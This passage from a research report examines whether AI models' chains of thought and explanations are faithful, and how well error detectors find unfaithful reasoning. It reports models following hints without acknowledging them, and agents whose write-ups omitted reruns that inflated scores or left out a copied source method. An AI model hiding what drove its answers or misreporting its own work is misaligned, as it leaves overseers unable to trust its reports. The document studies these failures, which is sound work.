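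A second version handles noisy questions, in which up to a fixed number of words may have been replaced by synonyms. It considers every question such replacements could produce and gives each word the highest score it gets in any of them. Any word in the set for the clean question is therefore also in the set for the noisy one. In tests on noisy questions, the ordinary method often exceeded the permitted loss, while the second version stayed within it with slightly larger sets. Li and Huai mention typing errors and ambiguous phrasing as reasons for the method, but the guarantee covers only replacements on its synonym lists, which would not normally include a mistyped drug name.

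The human labels also mean that the guarantee concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose a model chooses the longest option because it is often right. A faithful explanation would contain none of the words the annotators marked. If the model did this on many of the annotated questions and its scores reflected it, the method would still raise λ until the set contained enough of the marked words.

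### The same false reason every time

A language model that reads emergency department notes could learn to answer "pneumonia" whenever they name the chest clinic, because most patients the clinic refers have pneumonia. If one of these patients had a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, the model would answer "pneumonia" and cite those three signs. It would give the same explanation however the notes were reworded, as long as they still named the clinic. That explanation would be unfaithful because it leaves out the clinic's name, which led to the answer. Comparing it with human reasons wouldn't reveal the problem, since any doctor would cite the same three signs.

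Early answering might catch this case, since the model would already give its final answer after the first step. But the test would give the same result for a model that recognised pneumonia at once from the three signs. A better test is to delete the clinic's name and the signs separately and see which deletion changes the answer, though someone has to suspect the clinic's name first.

Explanations can also vary when the reasons they give are real. Suppose another model predicts that the 93-year-old intensive-care patient will die, and both her age and her high creatinine contribute to the prediction. Half of the model's samples contain two steps about her age, and the other half contain two steps about her kidneys. Every sample ends with the same third step, that her risk of death is high. Each explanation is partly true, because changing either value would change the prediction. An explanation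 about her age and one about her kidneys share one step out of three, so their agreement is 2/6, or 0.33.

| | Chest clinic | 93-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between explanations | 1 | 0.67 |
| Variance of graph distances | 0 | Above 0 |
| Do the stated reasons affect the prediction? | No | Yes |

A hospital that rejected explanations with agreement below 0.8 would keep the false one and reject the two that are partly true. For the 93-year-old, it would be better to show the doctor both explanations.

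Sampling also cannot show whether a particular chain of thought is faithful. When a language model answers a question ten times, each chain of thought may have guided the answer in its own run. Disagreement among the chains shows that the model can reach the answer in several ways, but the chain on the doctor's screen may still be faithful. Agreement does not show that it is, because consistent reasoning may not have produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, therefore tests the consistency of a model's reasoning separately from its influence on the answer.

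### Tests on newer models

These examples show that this can happen, but not how often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like the chest clinic. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

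The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from late 2025. Each model explained a decision about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted its decision on a similar real case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

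gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the accuracy of the predictions rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. This tests faithfulness without using human reasons as labels, because a prediction is right if it matches the model's own behaviour.

The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, but most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. The gain was 35.9% with the GPT-5 models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations that other companies' models wrote for the same answers. A model may therefore repeat an explanation because it is standard for that answer, not because it describes the model's own process.

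When given explanations from frontier models, all five predicting models were still wrong in roughly 6 to 9% of cases. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", although some of the predictions might have been wrong anyway. For breast cancer, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A hospital could use figures like this to decide which stated reasons to check first.

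The study also suggests that inconsistent answers are only partly to blame for unfaithful explanations. Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers sampled two open models repeatedly to estimate the highest gain possible given this inconsistency. The actual gain was 35.6% against a limit of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B, and 34.9% against a limit of 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Inconsistency thus accounted for only about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. Mayne and colleagues add that a faithful explanation should mention when the model might have answered differently, and that they never saw one that did.

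In a small further experiment, the models rated their confidence as high, medium or low. Higher confidence went with more useful explanations but not with more accurate answers, and small open models showed no consistent trend. The formula for flagged predictions at the start of this report leaves out this kind of link, where confidence is informative about the explanation but not about errors. The link may have a simpler reason. A model is often unsure when a case is close to its dividing line between yes and no, where a small difference between two patients can change its answer, so its behaviour there is hard to predict even from a faithful explanation.

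*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) also tested recent models, but its results are too erratic to settle much. Mehta suggests that unfaithful chains may be the confident and consistent ones, and tested this on 100 arithmetic problems with a version of early answering. The share of faithful chains from Claude Opus 4.5 was 27% with one sample per problem, 89% with five and 66% with twenty. Mehta scored each chain separately and drew them all with the same settings, so the number of samples should have made little difference to the average, and something probably went wrong in the measurement.

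In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) come closer to a controlled version of the hidden cue. They use a language model's probabilities to measure how much each step depends on the steps before it. Another model then identifies which earlier steps logically support each later one. The unfaithfulness score is the share of the dependence that falls on earlier steps without this logical support role. If 9 units of dependence fall on supporting steps and 1 on the rest, the score is 10%.

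In one experiment, the prompt supplied the model's own earlier answer, added that an expert considered it correct, and told the model not to mention this. These are the average scores for Qwen3 30B without and with the hidden answer:

| | Final answer | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 3.1% → 5.0% | 17.7% → 17.2% |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | 2.9% → 6.2% | 19.7% → 19.6% |
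| 2WikiMultiHopQA (multi-step factual questions) | 5.5% → 7.7% | 26.0% → 24.2% |

The hidden answer slightly raised the score for the final answer on all three datasets. The score for the whole chain hardly changed on the mathematics sets and fell on the factual questions, which made those chains look more faithful even though the prompt had told the model to hide something. The rise for the final answer may be small because the score takes the prompt as given and measures only dependence on earlier steps, or because the model would have reached the same answer without help.

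Liu and colleagues then compared the scores with the model's uncertainty about its answer. For all five open models they tested, more uncertain answers tended to be less faithful, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The measure itself may produce part of this correlation, because when the supporting steps settle the answer, both the uncertainty and the dependence on other steps are close to zero. For the chain as a whole, the correlations for Qwen3 30B were only 0.04 to 0.15. Wrong answers were no better a guide to faithfulness. On both mathematics sets, they came with slightly less faithful chains but slightly more faithful final answers, and on the factual questions the pattern was reversed.

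## Annotated chains of thought: how far wrong answers reveal unfaithful reasoning

Wrong answers were a poor guide to unfaithful reasoning in Liu and colleagues' data, but people who read the chains of thought have found a clearer link. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 1,000 chains that human annotators labelled faithful or unfaithful. Each question also has a known right answer, so we can count the four combinations from the tumour example and calculate how well even a perfect reliability estimate would find the unfaithful chains.

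### How the annotators labelled the chains

Shen and colleagues collected 378 questions. They took 100 each from LogiQA (logic puzzles from China's civil service exam), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra problems), and the other 78 from the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them step by step. All four are weak by late-2026 standards.

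Two annotators read each question, chain and answer. They were told that a chain can be faithful even if its steps contain errors, and that they should not judge whether the final answer was right. They were to call a chain unfaithful if its steps seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, or did not really connect the question to the answer. They first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But they had already discussed the difficult cases, so this doesn't show how often two independent readers would agree.

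Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could not see what happened inside the models, and they treat visible signs in the text as a substitute. The most common signs were skipped steps (24% of unfaithful chains) and explanations that focused on the chosen answer and neglected the others (20%).

### What a perfect error detector would catch

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited the published labels. They found that the documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, a mistake the benchmark's maintainers later corrected. These are the counts with the codes the right way round:

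| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |
| Right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |

Suppose a reliability estimate were perfect, so that it flagged all 514 wrong answers and none of the right ones. As a detector of unfaithful reasoning, it would catch 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains, or 69%. Only 45% of its flags would be correct, and 14% of the unflagged chains would still be unfaithful. It would leave 71% of the faithful chains unflagged. For a simple yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of the 69% and the 71%, or about 0.70. (Angdembay and colleagues report 0.703, using a separate faithful-or-unfaithful label that differs on 56 chains.)

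Explanations for wrong answers were less reliable here, by 32 percentage points compared with 20 in the invented example of 1,000 predictions. Yet staff who dismissed the reasoning behind every wrong answer would discard 281 faithful chains along with 233 unfaithful ones. Like the explanation that pointed to the cyst, the faithful chains show where the model went wrong.

The 69% also depends on how often the models were wrong, which was 39% of the time. Suppose a more accurate model is wrong only 5% of the time, and its reasoning is still unfaithful for 45% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would produce about 23 unfaithful chains with wrong answers and 129 with right ones. A perfect error detector would catch only 15% of the unfaithful chains, with an AUROC of 0.56. A more accurate model might have different rates of unfaithfulness, but unless its rate for right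 answers is much lower than 14%, error flags will miss most of its unfaithful reasoning.

### What an imperfect detector would catch

Real reliability estimates are sometimes wrong. Let *A* be an estimate's AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Let p₁ be the share of unfaithful chains that have wrong answers, and p₀ the share of faithful chains that do. The estimate's AUROC for detecting unfaithful reasoning is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain has a lower reliability estimate than a randomly chosen faithful one.

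| Unfaithful chain's answer | Faithful chain's answer | Chance of this pair | Chance that the unfaithful chain scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | p₁(1 − p₀) | A |
| Right | Wrong | (1 − p₁)p₀ | 1 − A |
| Both right or both wrong | | The remainder | 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

AUROC for unfaithful reasoning = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)(A − 0.5).

In the audited data, p₁ is 233/340, or 0.685, and p₀ is 281/963, or 0.292. The difference is 0.393, so less than two fifths of the detector's advantage over guessing carries over. The right-hand column below uses the counts Shen and colleagues gave in their paper before revising the data. Those counts are 189 faithful and 204 unfaithful chains with wrong answers, and 605 faithful and 185 unfaithful chains with right answers.

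| AUROC for wrong answers (A) | AUROC for unfaithful reasoning, audited data | AUROC for unfaithful reasoning, older counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Semantic entropy, for example, detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. With that value, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.61 for detecting unfaithful reasoning.

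The flag from the earlier workload example caught 80% of errors and flagged 10% of right answers. Applied to these 1,303 chains, it would flag about 490, of which 40% would be unfaithful. It would catch 58% of the unfaithful chains, and 18% of the unflagged chains would be unfaithful.

Like the earlier formula for flags, this one assumes that the reliability estimate carries no further information about faithfulness once we know whether the answer is right. An estimate that does carry further information could even exceed 0.70. For example, a model might be unusually uncertain when it justifies an answer it has not worked out, even if the answer is right.

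Shen and colleagues tested perplexity, a score related to confidence that is low when a model finds a text predictable. For the two models whose probabilities they could read, its kappa with the human labels was between −0.11 and 0.06, so it agreed with the annotators about as often as expected by chance. A better reliability estimate might still do more, because perplexity is a crude measure: a fluent sentence can be predictable even when the model is unsure of the answer.

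Unfaithful chains were also more common on hard and unfamiliar questions. On logic puzzles, the share rose from 18% for easy questions to 38% for hard ones. On biomedical questions, Shen and colleagues report 20% for familiar questions and 74% for out-of-distribution ones. That is the best evidence so far that a check like Nicora and colleagues' density score might help with language models' explanations, if someone could build one without the training data. But models also make more mistakes on such questions, so part of the rise may reflect the link between unfaithful chains and wrong answers.

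### Signals that go beyond right and wrong

Angdembay and colleagues tested several automatic signals and a language model judge separately on right and wrong answers, to see whether the scores measure anything beyond whether the answer is correct. Within either group, a score that only detects wrong answers has an AUROC of 0.5, because the answers are all right or all wrong.

| Signal of unfaithful reasoning | AUROC, wrong answers | AUROC, right answers |
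|---|---|---|
| Answer depends little on individual steps | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Answer depends heavily on individual steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Answer probabilities change a lot from step to step | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Many steps that do not follow from earlier ones | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Many steps | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Language-model judge | 0.68 | 0.83 |

(The judge read all 1,303 chains. The other results come from 633 chains by Llama and Qwen.)

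On wrong answers, none of the automatic signals was detectably better than guessing, although a small effect is possible. On right answers, some were moderately useful, but one of them, the number of steps that don't follow, mostly measured length. Longer chains contain more such steps, and their share of all steps was no better than chance on either right or wrong answers.

The first row is a standard test of faithfulness. It removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

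score = average of |P(answer with the full chain) − P(answer without one step)|.

A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depended on the steps, so the chain was faithful. But chains that humans labeled faithful scored lower on average than those labeled unfaithful. The most trustworthy group, faithful chains with right answers, had the lowest average score, 0.23. The average was 0.37 for faithful chains with wrong answers and about 0.40 for unfaithful chains, whether their answers were right or wrong.

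The reason, Angdembay and colleagues suggest, is that a model that can solve a problem will still reach the answer when a step is removed, whereas a model justifying an answer it could not have found needs every step. Early answering, which Tanneru and colleagues and Da and colleagues used as their standard of faithfulness, may share this fault. That would further weaken their evidence that consistent explanations are more faithful.

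The judge, GPT-4o mini, saw the question, the options and the full chain, but not the correct answer, and rated how unfaithful the reasoning seemed from 0 to 100. Its ratings detected unfaithful reasoning with an overall AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.703 for a perfect error detector. Part of the judge's performance came from detecting wrong answers, which its ratings did with an AUROC of 0.684. But if the ratings had carried no other information, the formula would give an AUROC of only 0.57 for unfaithful reasoning.

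The judge's AUROC was much higher on right answers (0.830) than on wrong ones (0.679). Even the lower figure is inflated, because it pools models and question sets with different rates of unfaithful reasoning. For each model alone, the AUROC on wrong answers was between 0.60 and 0.66. Results also varied by type of question. On algebra, the AUROC was 0.91 for right answers and 0.88 for wrong ones, while on TruthfulQA it was 0.72 and 0.60. A hospital's questions are probably more like those in TruthfulQA, where the answer depends on knowing facts, than like algebra, where a reader can check each line.

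The judge and the annotators also had similar instructions and read the same text. Their agreement shows that a language model can recognise reasoning that people find suspicious. Both could miss an unfaithful rationale that has no suspicious signs.

Angdembay and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal states. It separated faithful from unfaithful chains with an AUROC of 0.67 on wrong answers, where the automatic signals had failed. Its scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.70 on those 144 chains. For Qwen, the same method worked on right answers but not detectably on wrong ones. In both models, a classifier trained on right answers did not work on wrong ones, or vice versa, so a hospital could not train one classifier and apply it everywhere.

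### Uncertain answers and uncertain steps

Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness without human readers and found that more uncertain final answers tended to be less faithful (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80). If that link is real, it is extra information that the formula leaves out.

For the whole chain, however, the correlation with the answer's uncertainty was no higher than 0.24 in any model. Liu and colleagues also compared each step's score with the model's uncertainty while writing that step. These are the correlations on mathematics problems, by distance from the final answer:

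| | Final answer | One step away | Two steps | Three steps | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.07 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.48 |

In Llama's early steps the link was reversed, so the steps it wrote most confidently relied more on unsupported connections. Qwen3 30B was an exception when it could choose its own format. Its correlation fell from 0.48 at the answer to about 0.2 in earlier steps, but stayed positive. Still, the final answer is usually a single line that repeats the result of the last step. Staff need to know whether the reasoning above that line is faithful, and uncertainty was of little help in judging this.

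The formula for the score shows how the measure itself could produce part of the link at the final answer:

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂),

where D₂ is how much the answer's probabilities change when the model sees the supporting steps in addition to the question, and D₁ is how much they change again when it sees the remaining steps. Liu and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the probabilities given all the steps, which also enter into D₁. An invented example with two possible answers shows what can follow.

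| Probability of the chosen answer | Confident case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 50% | 50% |
| With supporting steps | 92% | 62% |
| With all steps | 99% | 73% |
| Unfaithfulness score | 12% | 47% |

The supporting steps and the remaining steps contribute equally to the log-odds in both cases, with each group adding 2.5 in the confident case and 0.5 in the uncertain one. The scores still differ by a factor of four because the measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives little weight to a change from 92% to 99%. A model could therefore rely on the two groups of steps in the same proportion every time and still look less faithful when it was unsure.

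The correlation may also have a real cause. If the supporting steps don't determine the answer, the model has to reach it some other way and will probably be less certain. Recalculating the shares in log-odds would show how much of the correlation remains. Until someone does this, the figures of 0.33 to 0.80 are not good evidence that uncertain answers have less faithful reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' results for wrong answers also differ from the annotators'. They used Cliff's delta, the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher unfaithfulness score than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. For whole chains, it was between 0.14 and 0.22 on mathematics, and −0.18 for Qwen3 30B on factual questions. The same statistic for the human labels is 0.32, the gap between 45% and 14%. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so their results need not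 match. The annotators may also have found a stronger link because they noticed the errors.

### How far to trust the labels

Angdembay and colleagues consider it plausible that the annotators knew which answers were right. Even without an answer key, a careful reader of an algebra solution will often spot a mistake. Annotators who know an answer is wrong have a reason to look for faults, and may become suspicious of a skipped step they would overlook in a correct solution. This would make wrong answers seem more strongly linked to unfaithful reasoning than they are.

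Angdembay and colleagues offer two replies, but neither removes the concern about the counts. The difference between right and wrong answers persists when they use the separate faithful-or-unfaithful label, but the same annotators supplied that label. The step-removal test also gives results in the wrong direction on chains that no annotator labelled, but all of those chains end in right answers, so they can't show whether unfaithful reasoning is more common with wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the 69% figure describes this benchmark's annotations and may not hold elsewhere.

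The share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers differs even between the benchmark's two versions. By the older counts, it was only 52%. The number of unfaithful chains with right answers later fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of chains grew. Changes that large suggest that many of the judgements were borderline.

Some published examples are debatable. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from a Greek term for deep sleep, and concluded correctly that it did not stand for anything. The annotators labelled this unfaithful because the model had supposedly overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows naturally, since a word taken from Greek is not an abbreviation. In another example, a model chose the answer that the Irish are an ethnic group where people love dancing, and the stated reason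 for the label was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". The annotator may have been right, but there is no way to tell from the text alone.

Annotators also miss unfaithful reasoning when it is coherent. The imaginary model that diagnosed pneumonia from the name of the chest clinic would write a chain with no gaps or contradictions, so an annotator would call it faithful. Annotators probably miss more of these chains when the answer is right, because there is no mistake to notice. If so, more than 107 unfaithful chains have right answers, and an error detector would catch less than 69% of unfaithful chains.

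### Answers that follow a hint

Researchers can introduce a cause of the model's answer themselves, so that they don't have to rely on a reader's impression. In a hint experiment, they ask the model a question twice, adding a hint such as "I think the answer is B" the second time. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

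*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the rate across Young's models was 53.9%. These rates depend partly on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

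A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Staff who see only the answer and its short justification would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements in the thinking text.

In hint experiments, the share of unfaithful reasoning that errors reveal depends on how often the hints are right, so no fixed figure can describe it. Suppose a model drops its own answer in 100 cases because a doctor suggested another diagnosis, and never mentions her suggestion. A perfect error detector would flag 20 of these unfaithful chains if she was right in 80 cases, but 80 if she was right in only 20, even though the model behaved the same way. Competent doctors are usually right, so in practice most of these chains would end in right answers and not be flagged.

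Angdembay and colleagues built a set of chains at this extreme. They took mathematics problems that Llama and Qwen had got wrong, added the right answer as a hint, and kept 255 chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Every answer in the set is right, so a perfect error detector would flag none of them. However, the hint may not have caused all the switches, because Llama solved 59% of its problems when it tried again without a hint.

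### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A language model's computation involves many influences at once, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They repeated the hint experiment with three small models and three kinds of hint, and for at least 80% of the switched answers, the chain did not mention the hint. They then tested those chains in other ways.

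One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for up to 60% with Llama 3.2 3B. Another test trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

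They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the chain. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with the original question and its original chain. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Keeping the original question but inserting the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises the probability from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the chains did not mention the professor.

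These results show that the chains influenced the answers. But a one-sided argument for the hinted answer would raise the model's probability for that answer even if the model wrote the argument only because of the hint. The doctor who suggested a pulmonary embolism would not learn from the chain that the model might have argued just as well for pneumonia. Whether we call the chain unfaithful or incomplete, she would overestimate how much independent support her diagnosis has.

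The distinction matters more for the human labels, because skipped steps and one-sided explanations, which are both omissions, account for about 44% of the unfaithful chains in FaithCoT-Bench. Leaving out an obvious line of algebra doesn't mislead anyone about how the model reached its answer. If annotators had counted only omissions that hid a decisive reason, they might have found fewer unfaithful chains, and the proportion of those with wrong answers could have been higher or lower.

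Zaman and Srivastava's last test asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled many chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. If 2 of 10 chains mention the hint, the probability is 0.20 for one chain and 1 − 56/120, or 0.53, for three. With the professor's suggestion, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 for 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, the small models' figures barely rose.

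Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model often omitted the hint for lack of space. But the formula would produce a rise for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, whatever the reason it omits it at other times. They reply that random mentions should produce a similar rise for every kind of hint, but the line for metadata hints would also be flat if the model almost never mentioned them.

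The result still suggests a practical use for repeated sampling, nearly the opposite of the one in the previous section. Tanneru and colleagues treated agreement between chains as a sign of a good explanation. If 9 chains give clinical reasons for pulmonary embolism and the tenth adds that the doctor had suggested it, a score based on agreement would be lowest for the tenth, the only one that reveals the hint. A hospital that samples several chains could instead show staff every reason that appears in any of them. This would help with suggestions like the doctor's, which some models mention fairly often, but would hardly help with cues that they almost never mention.

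## AI agents reporting on their own work

The questions in FaithCoT-Bench and the hint experiments were short and had known answers. An AI agent, a language model that runs commands, edits files and reads the results, may work for days on a question nobody has answered. It then writes up its result and explains how it got it. The person who set the task often has little besides this write-up to judge the work by.

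### Reruns missing from the write-up

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether agents can invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers expressed each agent's improvement as a share of SDPO's.

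On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the agents' work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. The researchers discovered this by reading the transcripts, in which both models had noted that reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

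Suppose a new method leaves the average score unchanged, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent runs the method ten times, the best score will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent that compares this score with a single run of the old method will usually find an improvement where there is none. Every number in the write-up could still be accurate, so a filter for doubtful claims would keep them all. The write-up is misleading because it doesn't say that there were ten runs.

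Owen and Bye accept that neither write-up was directly untrue, but both described in detail mechanisms that did little and barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had built on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was probably trained on data that included the SDPO paper. It got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO, and it never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. A flag for poor results would have missed this unfaithful account of the method's origin, because it came with the best result.

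Owen and Bye report no confidence scores for the write-ups, so the experiment can't show whether the inflated claims would have received lower ones.

### Two papers, graded by researchers who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when tabular data had shifted away from the data a model was trained on, which is closely related to the density check. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the research engineering.

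An AI agent can overstate a failure as well as a success when it reports on its own work. The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

A separate AI reviewer gave these agents something like a reliability estimate by grading each draft. It saw only the finished paper and a review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised the same objection as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics proves little. But it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed serious faults among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In their final reports, both agents cited the most lenient of three outside AI review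 tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how accurate the AI reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. They would need at least one good paper to calculate an AUROC.

The researchers also searched the logs and code for hidden or misrepresented experiments and found none in the final papers. Subagents (helpers to which the main agent delegates work) had invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check subagents' work, caught all five. GPT-5.6 Sol, which left its reruns out of the write-up in Epoch's experiment, recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with it.

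The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch's agents had to raise a score, which reruns can do. The agents in the other study had to write a publishable paper, and could do so by reporting a negative result. Two experiments can't settle this, but Sol's candour on one task poorly predicted its candour on the other. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that their core team was already sceptical that self-improving AI was imminent. Neither fact could easily explain the faults that the AI reviewer also found.

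### Fifty steps, each 98% reliable

Density and local-fit checks need comparable past cases. A new research project has none, and it isn't clear what would make two projects similar. A project also has no single outcome to predict. The paper on personas, for example, got 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 for quality and 1 for clarity, and its engineering worked. A reliability of 0.7 for the whole project would have no definite meaning until someone decided which of these counted as success.

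Even when success is well defined, errors accumulate. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *r*, and failures are independent, then

P(every step right) = rⁿ.

If errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 steps, each 98% reliable, has a 0.98⁵⁰ chance of getting every step right, or about 36%. To get the whole task right 90% of the time, it would need about 99.8% reliability at each step.

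Real steps are not independent, and the share of runs without errors depends heavily on how the steps are related. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of runs, the other 98% would have none. If no run had more than one error, the 50 risks of 2% would add up to 100%, so every run would have exactly one. Agents can also fix their mistakes. An agent that caught and fixed half of them would in effect be 99% reliable at each step, and would get about 60% of 50-step tasks right if the steps were independent. An overseer can't learn which of these situations applies from a per-step reliability estimate, however accurate it is.

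False alarms accumulate in the same way. Again assuming that steps are independent, a flag that wrongly marks 5% of correct steps would raise at least one false alarm in 92% of flawless 50-step runs.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares several ways to combine step-by-step confidence into one score: the last step's confidence, the average, the lowest value and the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* values). If an agent gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, these scores are 0.90, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.68. A threshold of 0.7 would pass the run under the first two rules and flag it under the other two. The choice of rule could matter more than how the confidence is obtained. The multiplied score also largely tracked the length of the run, which an overseer can count without asking the model anything.

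The same study separates an agent's doubt about its action from its doubt about the request. The researchers removed details such as colour or material from half of the shopping tasks, and an object or its destination from half of the household tasks. Before each action, the agent had to rate how much the request left open and ask for clarification if the rating reached 0.5. Averaged over five models, this improved F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, by roughly 0.28 over agents that gave only one confidence score. Asking about a specific kind of doubt can therefore work better than asking for a single confidence score, at least when someone knows in advance what might be missing.

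### Agents predicting their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks that each required fixing a fault in a large software project. Hidden tests determined whether the fix worked. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task description alone or after seeing the finished fix. In another version, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

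| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after seeing the fix | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the fix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is the easier problem to solve. For GPT, statistically recalibrating the ordinary estimates reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01. But recalibration keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.58, and staff would still have little idea which fixes to check.

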